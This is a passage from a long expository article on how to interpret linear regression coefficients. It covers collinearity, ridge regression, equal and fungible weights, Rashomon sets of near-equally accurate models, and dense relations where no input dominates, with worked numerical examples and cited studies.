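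This holds as long as new cases have the same correlations among their inputs. For a case with both inputs at 1, the formulas from the two samples both predict 0.51. For a case with input 1 at 1 and input 2 at −1, one predicts 0.80 and the other −0.80. Such a case would be rare in the original population, but an engineer could create one by adjusting one input and leaving the other alone. Hoerl and Kennard, who had industrial processes in mind, noted that anyone who treats the formula as a black box must warn its users not to use it to work out the effect of changing one input, a warning they called "a useless caution in practice".

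Eigenvectors also help explain why the signs are opposed. A combination of inputs has a small variance if its parts nearly cancel, so when inputs are positively correlated, the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues must contain weights of both signs. Suppose three inputs are light intensities at neighboring wavelengths. Adjacent ones correlate at 0.95 and the outer two at 0.95², or 0.90. Their eigenvectors are:

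| Eigenvalue | Weight of input 1 | Weight of input 2 | Weight of input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.87 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.00 | −0.71 |
| 0.03 | 0.41 | −0.81 | 0.41 |

The pattern of weights that alternates in sign has the smallest eigenvalue, so least squares magnifies it most. Sharma and colleagues cite a general result that, for longer series of this kind, the eigenvectors resemble waves and oscillate faster as the eigenvalues get smaller. The fitted coefficients can then switch between positive and negative along the series even if the real effects do not.

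### Superconductors and glass

Sharma and colleagues tested this account on their superconductor data and on a simulated liquid close to turning into glass. For the liquid, they predicted how far each particle moves on average over a set time. The inputs were six properties of the particle's surroundings, such as density and energy, each averaged over ten distances.

| | Superconductors | Glassy liquid |
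|---|---|---|
| Cases in the full dataset | 21,263 | 40,000 |
| Inputs | 81 | 60 |
| Smaller sample (10 cases per input) | 810 | 600 |
| Larger sample (200 cases per input) | 16,200 | 12,000 |
| R-squared on test data, larger sample | 0.735 | 0.739 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 31.5 | 21.3 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 0.00005 | 0.00000000000002 |

For each sample size, they drew 500 random samples from the full dataset (bootstrapping) and refitted the formula to each. In the smaller samples, the standard deviation of a coefficient across the refits was often at least as large as its average, so a researcher with only one such sample could not have trusted the coefficients. In the larger samples, the spread shrank substantially, but the averages hardly changed. The coefficients for the mean and geometric mean of atomic mass still had opposite signs, and the coefficients in the glass data still swung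 between neighboring distances.

The weighted mean of atomic radius has an inflation factor of about 10,000, so the other 80 inputs predict it with an R-squared of about 0.9999. Its coefficient is nevertheless one of the largest in the formula. The variance formula gives that coefficient a standard error of about 1.8 with 810 materials and about 0.4 with 16,200. The inflation factors in the glass data are even larger.

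The 500 refits are weaker evidence about the signs than their number suggests, because they all draw on the same 21,263 materials. Their agreement shows that the opposed signs are stable in this dataset, but a new collection of superconductors could give different results for the inputs with the most extreme inflation factors.

Sharma and colleagues regard opposed signs on similar inputs as physically inconsistent. They are right if a coefficient is supposed to measure an input's importance, but the difference between two near-duplicate inputs can itself be meaningful. The mean of positive numbers exceeds their geometric mean by more when the numbers are more unequal, so this pair of coefficients may partly reflect how much the atomic masses in a material differ. That reading is uncertain because the formula also includes the standard deviation and range of the masses, and their coefficients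 depend on this pair.

The same group had already met the problem in *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used a larger set of 276 inputs to describe each particle's surroundings. The predictions correlated at 0.87 with the actual movements on both training and test data. The coefficients changed sign between similar inputs, and their error bars were small compared with the largest coefficients, so a shortage of data did not cause the sign changes. The largest eigenvalue was about 10¹⁸ times the smallest, while the textbook threshold for a problem is a ratio of 1,000. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so it cannot distinguish an eigenvalue that small from zero.

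### Ridge regression

Ridge regression is the classic remedy. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

average squared error + α × sum of squared coefficients

where the penalty α is a positive number that the researcher sets. As Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains, this adds α to every eigenvalue, so none of them is close to zero any more. In each direction, the ridge coefficient is λ / (λ + α) times the least-squares one. With α at 0.1, the superconductor formula keeps 99.7 percent of its coefficient in the direction with the largest eigenvalue and 0.05 percent in the direction with the smallest.

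The inflation factor also has a ridge version, though statisticians disagree about how to define it. In the version that Sharma and colleagues use, each eigenvector contributes λ / (λ + α)² times the square of the input's weight in it. That fraction is largest when λ equals α, where it is 1 / (4α). Since an input's squared weights add up to one across all the eigenvectors, its inflation factor cannot exceed

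1 / (4α)

A penalty of 0.025 therefore limits the inflation factor to at most 10, and a penalty of 0.1 limits it to at most 2.5, however correlated the inputs are. Sharma and colleagues checked this on seven datasets, including wine quality, household energy use and the popularity of online news. Over a wide middle range of penalties, the largest inflation factor in each dataset was close to the limit.

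The penalty lowers variance but adds bias, because it pulls the coefficients from their least-squares values toward zero. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive penalty always reduces the expected total squared error of the coefficients, because as the penalty rises from zero, the variance at first falls faster than the squared bias grows. But the best penalty depends on the true coefficients, which nobody knows, and Hoerl and Kennard did not think an automatic rule could choose it.

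In the superconductor and glass data, a penalty of 0.1 worked well by most standards. Even with only ten cases per input, the coefficients varied much less between samples, their signs mostly stopped flipping and the predictions remained good. A penalty can also make predictions much more accurate. In the earlier glass study, predictions from a different set of 120 inputs had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual movements under least squares, and 0.87 with a penalty of 0.1. Sharma and colleagues attribute the poor result to severe overfitting. Rounding error may also have contributed, since sampling error alone should have little effect with about 20,000 training particles.

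It is tempting to conclude that ridge regression has recovered the real importance of each input. The two-input example shows why this does not follow. With the exact correlations of 0.52 and 0.48, the results for different penalties are:

| Penalty α | Coefficient of input 1 | Coefficient of input 2 | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | −0.14 | 0.272 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | −0.08 | 0.272 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.270 |
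| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.265 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.228 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 0.1 changes input 2's coefficient from negative to positive but changes R-squared by less than 0.01, so test data would hardly help anyone choose between the two formulas. The 276-input glass formula behaves the same way on a larger scale. As Sharma and colleagues increased the penalty through several orders of magnitude, the relative sizes of the coefficients changed "chaotically" while accuracy stayed flat. The relative sizes became stable only from about 0.1 upward, where accuracy was starting to fall. They tentatively chose 0.1, but they argue in both papers that predictive accuracy is not enough reason to choose a particular penalty when the aim is to interpret the coefficients.

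The signs look sensible because the ridge coefficients become proportional to the inputs' separate correlations with the outcome as the penalty grows very large. A moderate penalty gives coefficients somewhere between those correlations and the least-squares coefficients. Near-duplicates have similar correlations with the outcome, so a large enough penalty will give them similar coefficients whether or not their effects are similar.

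*Elliptical Insights* (2013) gives another explanation, which goes back to the statistician Donald Marquardt. Ridge regression is equivalent to least squares on the real data plus some fictitious cases in which the inputs are uncorrelated and the outcome is always zero. The real data contain little information about the soft directions, so the fictitious cases largely determine the estimates there. The estimates also depend on the inputs' units of measurement, so analysts usually standardize the inputs first, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes.

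The penalty matters most when there are more inputs than cases. *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Regression Coefficients by Comparison with Linearized Compressing Features* (2024) predicts battery life from 1,000 inputs, with only 124 batteries. At least 876 directions therefore have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, and moving the coefficients along them does not change the prediction for any of the 124 batteries. Ridge regression sets the coefficients to zero in all these directions, so it cannot recover the true coefficients if they are not zero there. An earlier battery study, *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2023), warns that this can make it impossible to get close to the true coefficients even when the underlying relation is linear.

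Sharma and colleagues conclude that interpretation requires choosing fewer inputs, which raises difficulties of its own.

### Whether more data helps

The instability, at least, is a problem of small samples. In *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026) simulated a formula with six inputs in which the coefficient of interest had a true value of 2. They varied its inflation factor from 1 to 50 and the sample size from 100 to 100,000 cases, with 1,000 datasets for each combination. At an inflation factor of 50, the average error in the coefficient was 0.99 with 100 cases and 0.03 with 100,000. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time throughout, so the intervals were wide when the estimates were poor.

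They also recorded how often the whole interval lay within 0.189 of the true value. This share fell to zero at an inflation factor of 3 with 1,000 cases, 15 with 5,000 and 30 with 10,000. The number of cases divided by the inflation factor is about 333 each time, which fits the variance formula, where the two numbers matter only through their ratio. Researchers often exclude inputs with an inflation factor above 4 or 10, and the simulation is a good argument against applying such cutoffs without regard to sample size.

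A larger sample does not remove opposed signs. If the population correlations are 0.52 and 0.48, a sample of 10,000 cases gives input 2 a coefficient of about −0.14 with a standard error of 0.03, and more data makes the negative sign more certain.

That certainty is misleading if the formula leaves something out. Suppose both inputs have a true effect of 0.26, so each should correlate with the outcome at 0.50, but an unmeasured influence raises one correlation by 0.02 and lowers the other by 0.02. The gap between the coefficients equals the gap between the correlations divided by 1 − 0.95, so it is 20 times as large. The coefficients are again 0.66 and −0.14. With 10,000 cases, the negative coefficient is about five standard errors below zero, and a larger sample will not correct its sign.

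Kalnins (2018), in *Multicollinearity*, analyzes two inputs that are correlated because of an unobserved common factor. Their estimated coefficients can tend toward infinity in opposite directions even if the real effects are small and have the same sign. Kalnins found 64 recent articles in the *Strategic Management Journal* that reported pairs of large, opposed coefficients with strong statistical significance. Those findings aren't necessarily wrong, since a genuine suppressor can produce the same pattern. Inflation factors don't identify the doubtful ones. Kalnins advises caution once the correlation between two inputs reaches about 0.3, where the inflation factor is only 1.1.

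Researchers disagree about whether dropping one of the correlated inputs helps. Van der Lubbe and colleagues repeated their simulation with all six inputs correlated and left out one whose true coefficient was 3. According to the omitted-variable formula, this makes the coefficient of interest too high by about 0.3 when the inflation factor is 1.1 and by about 0.6 when it is 50, whatever the sample size. They conclude that removing inputs just to reduce collinearity usually makes matters worse. *When does multicollinearity bias coefficients and cause type 1 errors?*, which extends Kalnins's analysis, finds that leaving out a correlated input can make the remaining coefficient more accurate, and recommends reporting the results both ways.

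The two conclusions rest on different assumptions. In the simulation, the six-input formula was correct by construction, so removing an input could only harm it. When there is an unobserved common factor, even the fullest available formula omits it. Researchers with real data seldom know which situation applies, so reporting both versions seems safer.

Adding more cases of the same kind does not change the small eigenvalues. To increase them, a researcher needs cases in which the inputs are less correlated, for example from an experiment that varies each input separately. Even an experiment could only partly separate the mean and geometric mean of atomic mass, because both are averages of the same few numbers.

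## Why many different weightings predict almost equally well

Collinearity lets some coefficients change a great deal with almost no loss of accuracy, but moderate changes reduce accuracy only slightly even without it. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) gives the example of a single standardized input that correlates at 0.9 with the outcome. The best coefficient is 0.9, which accounts for 81 percent of the variance, and any coefficient from 0.8 to 1.0 still accounts for at least 80 percent. Wainer quotes the psychologist Bert Green's phrase for this, the "flabbiness of regression".

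### The flat maximum

If a formula has only one coefficient and it is off by d, R-squared falls by d². An error of 0.1 therefore lowers R-squared by 0.01, and an error of 0.01 lowers it by only 0.0001. On a graph of R-squared against the coefficient, the curve is nearly level around its highest point. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum.

Correlated inputs make the top flatter still. Suppose an analyst moves one coefficient by d and then refits all the others. The other inputs make up for whatever part of this input they can predict, so the predictions change only through the remainder. For a standardized input, the remainder's variance is one divided by the variance inflation factor. Therefore

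loss of R-squared = d² / variance inflation factor

If the analyst is willing to lose 0.005 of R-squared, a coefficient can move in either direction by the square root of the product of 0.005 and its inflation factor. That is 0.07 for an input uncorrelated with the others, 0.22 at an inflation factor of 10, and 7 at an inflation factor of 10,000, which is roughly that of the weighted mean atomic radius in the superconductor data. The number of cases does not appear in this calculation, so more data does not narrow the range, although it does make the coefficient that maximizes R-squared more certain.

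A second relation holds for any weighting of the inputs, however the analyst arrived at it. Least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every input, so they are also uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the inputs. It follows that

correlation of a weighting with the outcome = its correlation with the best formula's predictions × the best formula's correlation with the outcome

The choice of weights matters less when the predictions from different weightings correlate more strongly. A weighting whose predictions correlate at 0.95 with those of the best weighting achieves 0.95², or about 90 percent, of the best R-squared, once the analyst has put its predictions on the right scale.

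### Wilks's theorem

The statistician Samuel Wilks published a theorem about the correlations between weighted sums in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938). As *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) summarizes it, almost all weighted sums of the same inputs correlate highly with one another under common conditions: there are many inputs, the inputs correlate positively with one another, and all the weights are positive. An analyst can often meet the last two conditions by reversing some scales, for example by counting days present instead of days absent.

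The effect holds even for formulas that share no inputs. Suppose all inputs are standardized and every pair correlates at 0.3. One formula averages m of them, and another averages m different ones.

1. The covariance between the two averages is 0.3, because every input in one correlates at 0.3 with every input in the other.
2. The variance of each average is 0.3 + 0.7/m. The 0.3 comes from what all the inputs share, and the 0.7 from what is peculiar to each, which averaging divides by m.
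3. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, or 0.3m / (0.7 + 0.3m).

This gives a correlation between two formulas built from different inputs of 0.46 with two inputs each, 0.81 with ten and 0.96 with fifty. The inputs' individual peculiarities cancel out, so both formulas end up measuring what the inputs have in common. Formulas that weight the same inputs differently agree even more closely. If the weights are random numbers between 0 and 1, two such formulas correlate at about 0.95 with ten inputs and about 0.99 with fifty.

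Each condition matters. Dawes (1979) points out in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that with only two uncorrelated inputs, X and Y, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at just 0.80. The signs of the weights matter even more. If fifty inputs all correlate with each other at 0.3, a formula that adds half of them and subtracts the other half gives predictions uncorrelated with the plain sum, because the part the inputs share cancels out. Wilks's theorem therefore does not cover formulas such as the superconductor one, where similar inputs have coefficients of opposite sign. Different weightings predict almost equally well there because of collinearity.

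The 1998 article concludes that weights don't matter when an organization ranks candidates and selects from the top, because the ranking stays almost the same. That seems too strong for candidates near the cutoff. If two sets of normally distributed scores correlate at 0.95, about one in five people in the top tenth on one set are not in the top tenth on the other.

### Replacing the coefficients with equal weights

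Wainer proposed giving every input the same weight. The equal-weights theorem assumes k uncorrelated, standardized inputs whose true coefficients lie between 0.25 and 0.75, with every value in that range equally likely. Replacing every coefficient with 0.5 should then reduce R-squared by less than k/96 on average.

This figure is half the correct value. Each input adds the square of its coefficient's distance from 0.5 to the loss, so the average loss per input is the variance of a uniform variable of width 0.5, which is 0.5²/12, or 1/48. Wainer integrated the squared distance over the interval but did not divide by the interval's width, which gives 1/96. *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures* (Connolly, 1979) reports that Laughlin corrected this error in 1978. It also reports that Pruzek and Frederick showed the theorem to be much less general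 than Wainer had claimed, but that Wainer stood by the original conclusion.

The range of coefficients in Wainer's theorem also limits it, as stated, to formulas with a handful of inputs, each of them a strong predictor. For uncorrelated inputs, the squared coefficients add up to R-squared, which cannot exceed 1. The average squared coefficient in Wainer's range is 0.27, so three inputs would typically account for 81 percent of the variance, and four would have to account for 108 percent. Even if every coefficient were at the bottom of the range, a formula could have no more than sixteen inputs.

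The conclusion holds up better when we express the loss as a share of R-squared. With three inputs in Wainer's range, equal weights reduce R-squared by 1/13, or about 8 percent. The share is the same for 100 uncorrelated inputs with coefficients spread evenly between 0.04 and 0.12. Their R-squared is 0.69, and giving each input a coefficient of 0.08 reduces it to 0.64. Positive correlations among the inputs make the share smaller, as we would expect from Wilks's theorem. For ten inputs that correlate at 0.3, with the same relative spread of coefficients, the share is only about 2 percent.

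Wainer's recipe is to reverse inputs where necessary so that higher values predict higher outcomes, discard any whose direction is unclear, standardize the rest and add them up. This works badly when there is a suppressor, such as the noise input B in the formula A − B. Someone following the recipe might well discard B, which would cut R-squared from 1 to 0.5. Adding B to A would lower it to 0.2. Wainer does mention that persistent negative weights may indicate suppression and need a closer look.

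Connolly instead worries that positive correlations among the inputs don't show what those inputs have in common. Two intelligence tests might correlate at 0.71 because both are good measures of intelligence, in which case their average would correlate with intelligence at about 0.91. But they might also correlate at 0.71 only because both require people to read the instructions, in which case their average could be worthless as a measure of intelligence, and so could any other formula that agrees with it.

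### Tests of equal and random weights

Dawes collected evidence from real predictions. For each dataset, Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, had built 10,000 formulas with random weights. They chose the sign of each weight in advance, so that every input counted in the expected direction, and drew its size from a normal distribution. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes. "Regression on new cases" refers to fitted weights applied to test data.

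| Outcome | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression on new cases | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students in Illinois | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 graduate students in Oregon | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

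Dawes lists five studies, and equal weights beat the average human judge in all of them. But two of the studies predict the grades of the same 90 students and differ only in the judges compared with the formulas. Another study, which uses ellipses, is weak evidence for equal weights because the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value with a rule that treats size, eccentricity and grayness alike.

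In both groups of students, equal weights predicted new cases better than regression weights did. The Illinois data had ten inputs, or nine students per input. Dawes estimates that regression needs at least 15 to 20 cases per input before it does better than equal weights. The patient data had eleven test scores, or 78 patients per input, and regression did much better there. It had an R-squared of 0.21, compared with 0.12 for equal weights, so equal weights explained only a little over half as much of the variance.

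Equal weights are a sensible choice for small samples because they cannot overfit. But the results do not support Wainer's view that unequal weights are very rarely needed for prediction. Random weights did worse than equal ones in every dataset and kept only about half of the optimal R-squared in the three datasets of patients and students. In real data, R-squared changes little close to the optimal weights, but weights chosen without looking at the outcome can be far enough from the optimum to predict noticeably worse.

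### Infinitely many formulas with the same accuracy

Waller (2008) showed in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that with three or more inputs, infinitely many sets of weights give a chosen R-squared just below the maximum. Waller calls these weights fungible, meaning interchangeable, because they are equally accurate.

Geometry shows why three inputs are needed. Each formula's predictions can be drawn as an arrow from a common point. The correlation between two sets of predictions is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Formulas with the same R-squared have the same correlation with the best formula's predictions, so their arrows are all at the same angle to the best formula's arrow. With two inputs, all the arrows lie in a plane, and only two directions make that angle, one on either side of the best arrow. With three inputs, the arrows can point anywhere in three-dimensional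 space, and those at that angle form a cone around the best arrow.

A worked example on UCLA's statistics website predicts the writing scores of 200 students from their reading, mathematics and science scores. The best-fitting weights give an R-squared of 0.467. A program then generated 200 sets of weights that each give an R-squared of 0.462, so their predictions correlate at 0.995 with those of the best-fitting weights. Three of these sets are shown below the best fit.

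| Set of standardized weights | Reading | Mathematics | Science | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.467 |
| Set with the largest reading weight | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.462 |
| Set with the largest mathematics weight | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.462 |
| Set with the largest science weight | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.462 |

Any of the three subjects can have the largest weight, and the reading weight runs from 0.15 to 0.35 across all 200 sets. The inputs are not severely collinear, with variance inflation factors of only about 2. The range from sampling error is even wider, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.40 for the best reading weight. With 20,000 students instead of 200, that interval would be a tenth as wide, but the range of fungible weights would stay the same if the correlations did.

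Weights that fit worse than the best ones can be ignored for prediction, but they matter for learning about the world, because the best-fitting coefficients are the true effects only if the formula leaves out nothing that matters. In the earlier example of an unmeasured influence on two inputs that correlate at 0.95, the true coefficients fit slightly worse than the least-squares ones, so a researcher who considered only the best fit would have rejected them.

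### Breiman's Rashomon effect

Formulas of similar accuracy can also differ in which inputs they contain. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same incident. In his example, an analyst has 30 inputs and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five. The analyst would normally pick the one with the smallest error, but many others usually have an error within 1 percent of that.

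Breiman gives three formulas that predict almost equally well. Only one input appears in more than one of them, and its coefficient is −0.6 in one formula and −13.2 in another. Breiman writes that "each one tells a different story about which variables are important". Formulas with no inputs in common can still make similar predictions when the inputs are highly correlated. If all 30 inputs correlated at 0.8, the averages of two separate groups of five would correlate at 0.95.

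The three formulas are invented, but Breiman had seen the same thing in practice. Removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce quite a different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac found that credit scoring models with anywhere from 27 to 36 applicant characteristics all performed equally well on test data.

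As a remedy, Breiman suggested averaging many competing models, which can improve both accuracy and stability. Averaging does not help someone who wants a short list of important inputs, because the average of many five-input formulas may contain all 30.

### The modern Rashomon set

Later researchers made the effect measurable by studying the Rashomon set, meaning all the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three properties of the set: how many models it contains, how much their predictions differ, and how much they differ in the inputs they rely on.

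If we treat each list of coefficients in a linear formula as a point in space, the Rashomon set is a solid ellipsoid around the least-squares solution. It is longest in the directions of the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. In the superconductor data, a margin of 0.005 in R-squared lets the coefficients move a distance of about 10 in the softest direction and 0.013 in the stiffest. For neural networks, computing the whole set is generally infeasible, so researchers train many networks and keep the good ones. This sample can miss models that training never reaches, so the true variety may be greater.

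Rudin argues that noise in the outcome makes Rashomon sets large. This holds for linear formulas, at least when the allowed loss in accuracy is fixed. If the best R-squared is 0.467, the predictions of a formula that loses 0.005 must correlate at 0.995 with the best predictions. A correlation of 0.95 is enough if the best R-squared is only 0.05. Equally accurate formulas can therefore disagree more about individual cases when the outcome is harder to predict.

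Some sets are very large in practice. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports that most randomly sampled linear models fell within the margin on two datasets, Adult and Health, even when the margin was small. On a third, German Credit, a substantial share fell outside it.

### How much importance varies across good models

Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, measured how much an input's importance varies across models trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They shuffled one input at a time, recorded how much worse each model's predictions became, and rescaled the results so that each model's most important input scored 1. Among near-optimal decision trees, two yes-or-no inputs about prior offenses scored anywhere from 0 to 1, so either could be the most important input in one tree and irrelevant in another. Both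 inputs come from the same count of prior offenses, so a tree can probably often use one in place of the other.

They then searched across several kinds of model, including neural networks and boosted trees, and kept those with an error within 5 percent of the lowest. For one of the two inputs, most scores now lay between 0.25 and 0.6, whereas most of the trees' scores had been near 0 or near 1. A researcher who had examined only trees would have misjudged how much good models rely on that input. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds the same disagreement between accurate models of different kinds, in 93,510 comparisons over 24 datasets.

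The importance ranking of inputs in the single best model can be a poor guide to their importance across all the models that predict almost as well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the ranking from the best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, but 0.02 on one called anneal and −0.22 on one called bank. Using the 100 best trees instead of one raised these figures to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64.

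*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that such reversals are unavoidable when inputs are collinear. Its core argument is that if a model relies more on input 1 than on input 2, exchanging the two inputs wherever the model uses them produces a new model that relies more on input 2. The new model is exactly as accurate as the original if the inputs are interchangeable in the data.

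Real inputs are seldom exactly interchangeable, so reversing the order of their coefficients usually lowers R-squared somewhat. For the two inputs with a correlation of 0.95 and best coefficients of 0.66 and −0.14, the reversal that lowers R-squared least moves the coefficients just past the point where both are 0.26. R-squared then falls by slightly more than 0.016. Whether the ranking is ambiguous therefore depends on whether the researcher regards a loss of 0.016 as negligible.

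The proof does not cover procedures that always produce the same single model, such as least squares. Even so, the other formulas in the Rashomon set predict almost as well as the least-squares formula, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer its ranking of the inputs to theirs.

### Reporting what the good formulas share

A researcher can report what all the formulas in the set have in common instead of picking one. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as giving the range or distribution of each input's importance across the set, or reporting that one input matters more than another only when this holds for every formula in the set.

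In the writing-score example, every set of weights with an R-squared of 0.462 gives positive weights to reading, mathematics and science. The researcher can therefore report that a better score in each subject goes with a better predicted writing score, other scores being equal, but not which subject matters most. When two inputs are near-duplicates, the sum of their coefficients is worth reporting, but the separate coefficients are not. For the two inputs that correlate at 0.95, a margin of 0.005 allows the gap between the coefficients to be anything from 0.35 to 1.25, but their sum must lie between 0.44 and 0.58.

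Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, do this for formulas limited to a few inputs. Their program can find every good choice of inputs or, where there are too many, a specified number of the best. In one test, they simulated 1,000 cases with 1,000 inputs, where neighboring inputs correlated at 0.9 and only ten evenly spaced inputs affected the outcome. They then collected the 1,000 best formulas with at most ten inputs and counted how often each input appeared. The most frequent inputs were almost exactly the ten that affected the outcome. The main exception was input 599, which appeared in place of its neighbor, input 600. The two had similar importance scores across the collection, which showed that they were close substitutes, something the single best formula would not have revealed.

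The test was favorable because the real inputs were a hundred places apart and practically uncorrelated. If an outcome depends on something that twenty near-duplicate inputs all measure, each may appear in only a few of the good formulas, so a low count does not show that an input is irrelevant. Liu and Lodi allow for this by treating intermediate counts as a possible sign that correlated inputs can replace one another.

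The features the formulas share also depend on the margin. In the writing example, dropping science would lower R-squared by about 0.023. With any margin larger than that, the set includes formulas in which science has a negative weight, so the researcher can no longer report the sign of that weight. No statistical rule determines the right margin, so a careful report would give results for more than one.

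All the formulas in the Rashomon set can also agree about an input's effect and still be wrong, because nobody measured another relevant input. In the invented flu data, if the researcher has no record of vulnerability, every formula that predicts accurately from vaccination alone will give vaccination a positive coefficient, which is the wrong sign for the vaccine's effect.

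## When many inputs matter a little and none matters much

Researchers who ask what all the good formulas have in common usually hope for a short list of important inputs. Such a list describes the formulas fairly only if a few inputs account for most of their predictive power. In many formulas each input contributes only a little, so any short list leaves out nearly all of what the predictions depend on.

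### Measuring dominance

To find out how much a formula depends on an input, an analyst can remove it, refit the others and see what share of the explained variance disappears. If the share is large, the input dominates. Removing an input amounts to moving its coefficient to zero, which costs the square of that distance divided by the variance inflation factor. For standardized quantities, therefore,

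share lost without an input = coefficient² / (variance inflation factor × R-squared)

Lipton's essay for KDnuggets mentions inputs that have a high weight but take the same value 95 percent of the time. Such an input rarely explains why one prediction is higher than another. Standardizing the coefficients accounts for this, because the input's small standard deviation makes its coefficient small.

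In the formula that predicts writing scores, the shares are roughly 7 percent for reading, 11 percent for mathematics and 5 percent for science. They add up to less than a quarter because the three subjects overlap, so any two can explain most of what the third explains. With a suppressor, the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. For example, in the formula A − B, where B cancels the noise in A, removing A eliminates all of the formula's explanatory power, and removing B eliminates half.

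An input's share of the explained variance can be small because the input has substitutes or because it contributes little. If two inputs correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.50 with the outcome, removing either one loses only 2.5 percent of the explained variance, but removing both loses all of it. With 100 uncorrelated inputs of equal weight, removing one loses 1 percent and removing two loses 2 percent. An analyst can tell these situations apart by removing inputs in groups.

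A relation is sparse if the outcome depends on a few inputs, and dense if it depends on many that each contribute a little. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, point out that whether a relation is sparse depends on how the researcher defines the inputs. If only the average of 100 inputs matters, the relation is dense in the 100 inputs but sparse when the average is used as a single input. Anyone can construct such a combination after the fact (the formula's own prediction is one), so they argue that asking whether a relation is sparse makes sense only for inputs chosen without looking at the outcome.

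### What a short explanation leaves out

If a formula has 100 uncorrelated inputs of equal weight, an explanation that names ten of them covers a tenth of the variation the formula explains.

Explaining a single case is somewhat easier, because the explanation can name the ten terms that are largest for that case. If the inputs are normally distributed, those ten terms account for only about 44 percent of the variance in the predictions. In roughly one case in four, the ten largest terms add up to a positive number but the full prediction is below average, or the reverse. Covering 90 percent of the variance would require listing about 45 terms.

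When a model has a million inputs, the case Lipton asked about in 2015, a short explanation leaves out almost everything that determines the prediction. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal weights, the ten largest terms for a given case account for about 0.02 percent of the variance in the predictions, and their sum points in the same direction as the prediction only slightly more than half the time. Lipton points out that people sometimes build linear models precisely to learn from more inputs than anyone could consciously consider, and a model built for that purpose will therefore lack a short explanation.

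### Why dense relations are common

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the tendency of almost everything in psychology and sociology to correlate with almost everything else. Meehl and David Lykken compared 15 characteristics of 57,000 high-school students in Minnesota, and all 105 pairs had a statistically significant association. With that many students, a correlation of 0.01 is enough for significance. The result is therefore good evidence that correlations of exactly zero are rare, but it shows little about how strong the associations are.

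The statistician Cosma Shalizi gives a reason to expect this in *What Is the Right Null Model for Linear Regression?* Suppose a social system consists of a very large number of quantities, each of which directly influences only a few others. Researchers can't measure those quantities, so they measure a small number of aggregates, such as average income or a questionnaire score, each of which mixes many of them. Shalizi's intuition is that the coefficients of such aggregates should rarely be zero, even for aggregates with no substantive connection to the outcome. Shalizi does not fully trust this intuition and offers it as a problem for somebody to work out.

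For example, suppose there are ten uncorrelated hidden quantities with equal variance, and the outcome equals the first. The researcher has nine inputs. Input 1 is the sum of hidden quantities 1 and 2, input 2 is the sum of 2 and 3, and so on up to input 9. Only input 1 contains the outcome, and the other eight are uncorrelated with it. Yet none of the least-squares coefficients is zero. They are 0.9, −0.8, 0.7, −0.6 and so on down to 0.1. Input 2 helps remove hidden quantity 2 from input 1, input 3 helps remove hidden quantity 3 from input 2, and so on. R-squared is 0.9, against 0.5 for input 1 alone. The example supports Shalizi's point about zeros, but input 1 still dominates, since R-squared falls to zero without it.

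Arithmetic partly explains why no input dominates. If the inputs are uncorrelated, their squared correlations with the outcome add up to R-squared, which cannot exceed 1. At most 11 uncorrelated inputs can therefore correlate with an outcome at 0.3 or more, and at most 100 at 0.1 or more. *The piranha problem* (Tosh, Greengard and colleagues, 2021) collects several theorems of this kind.

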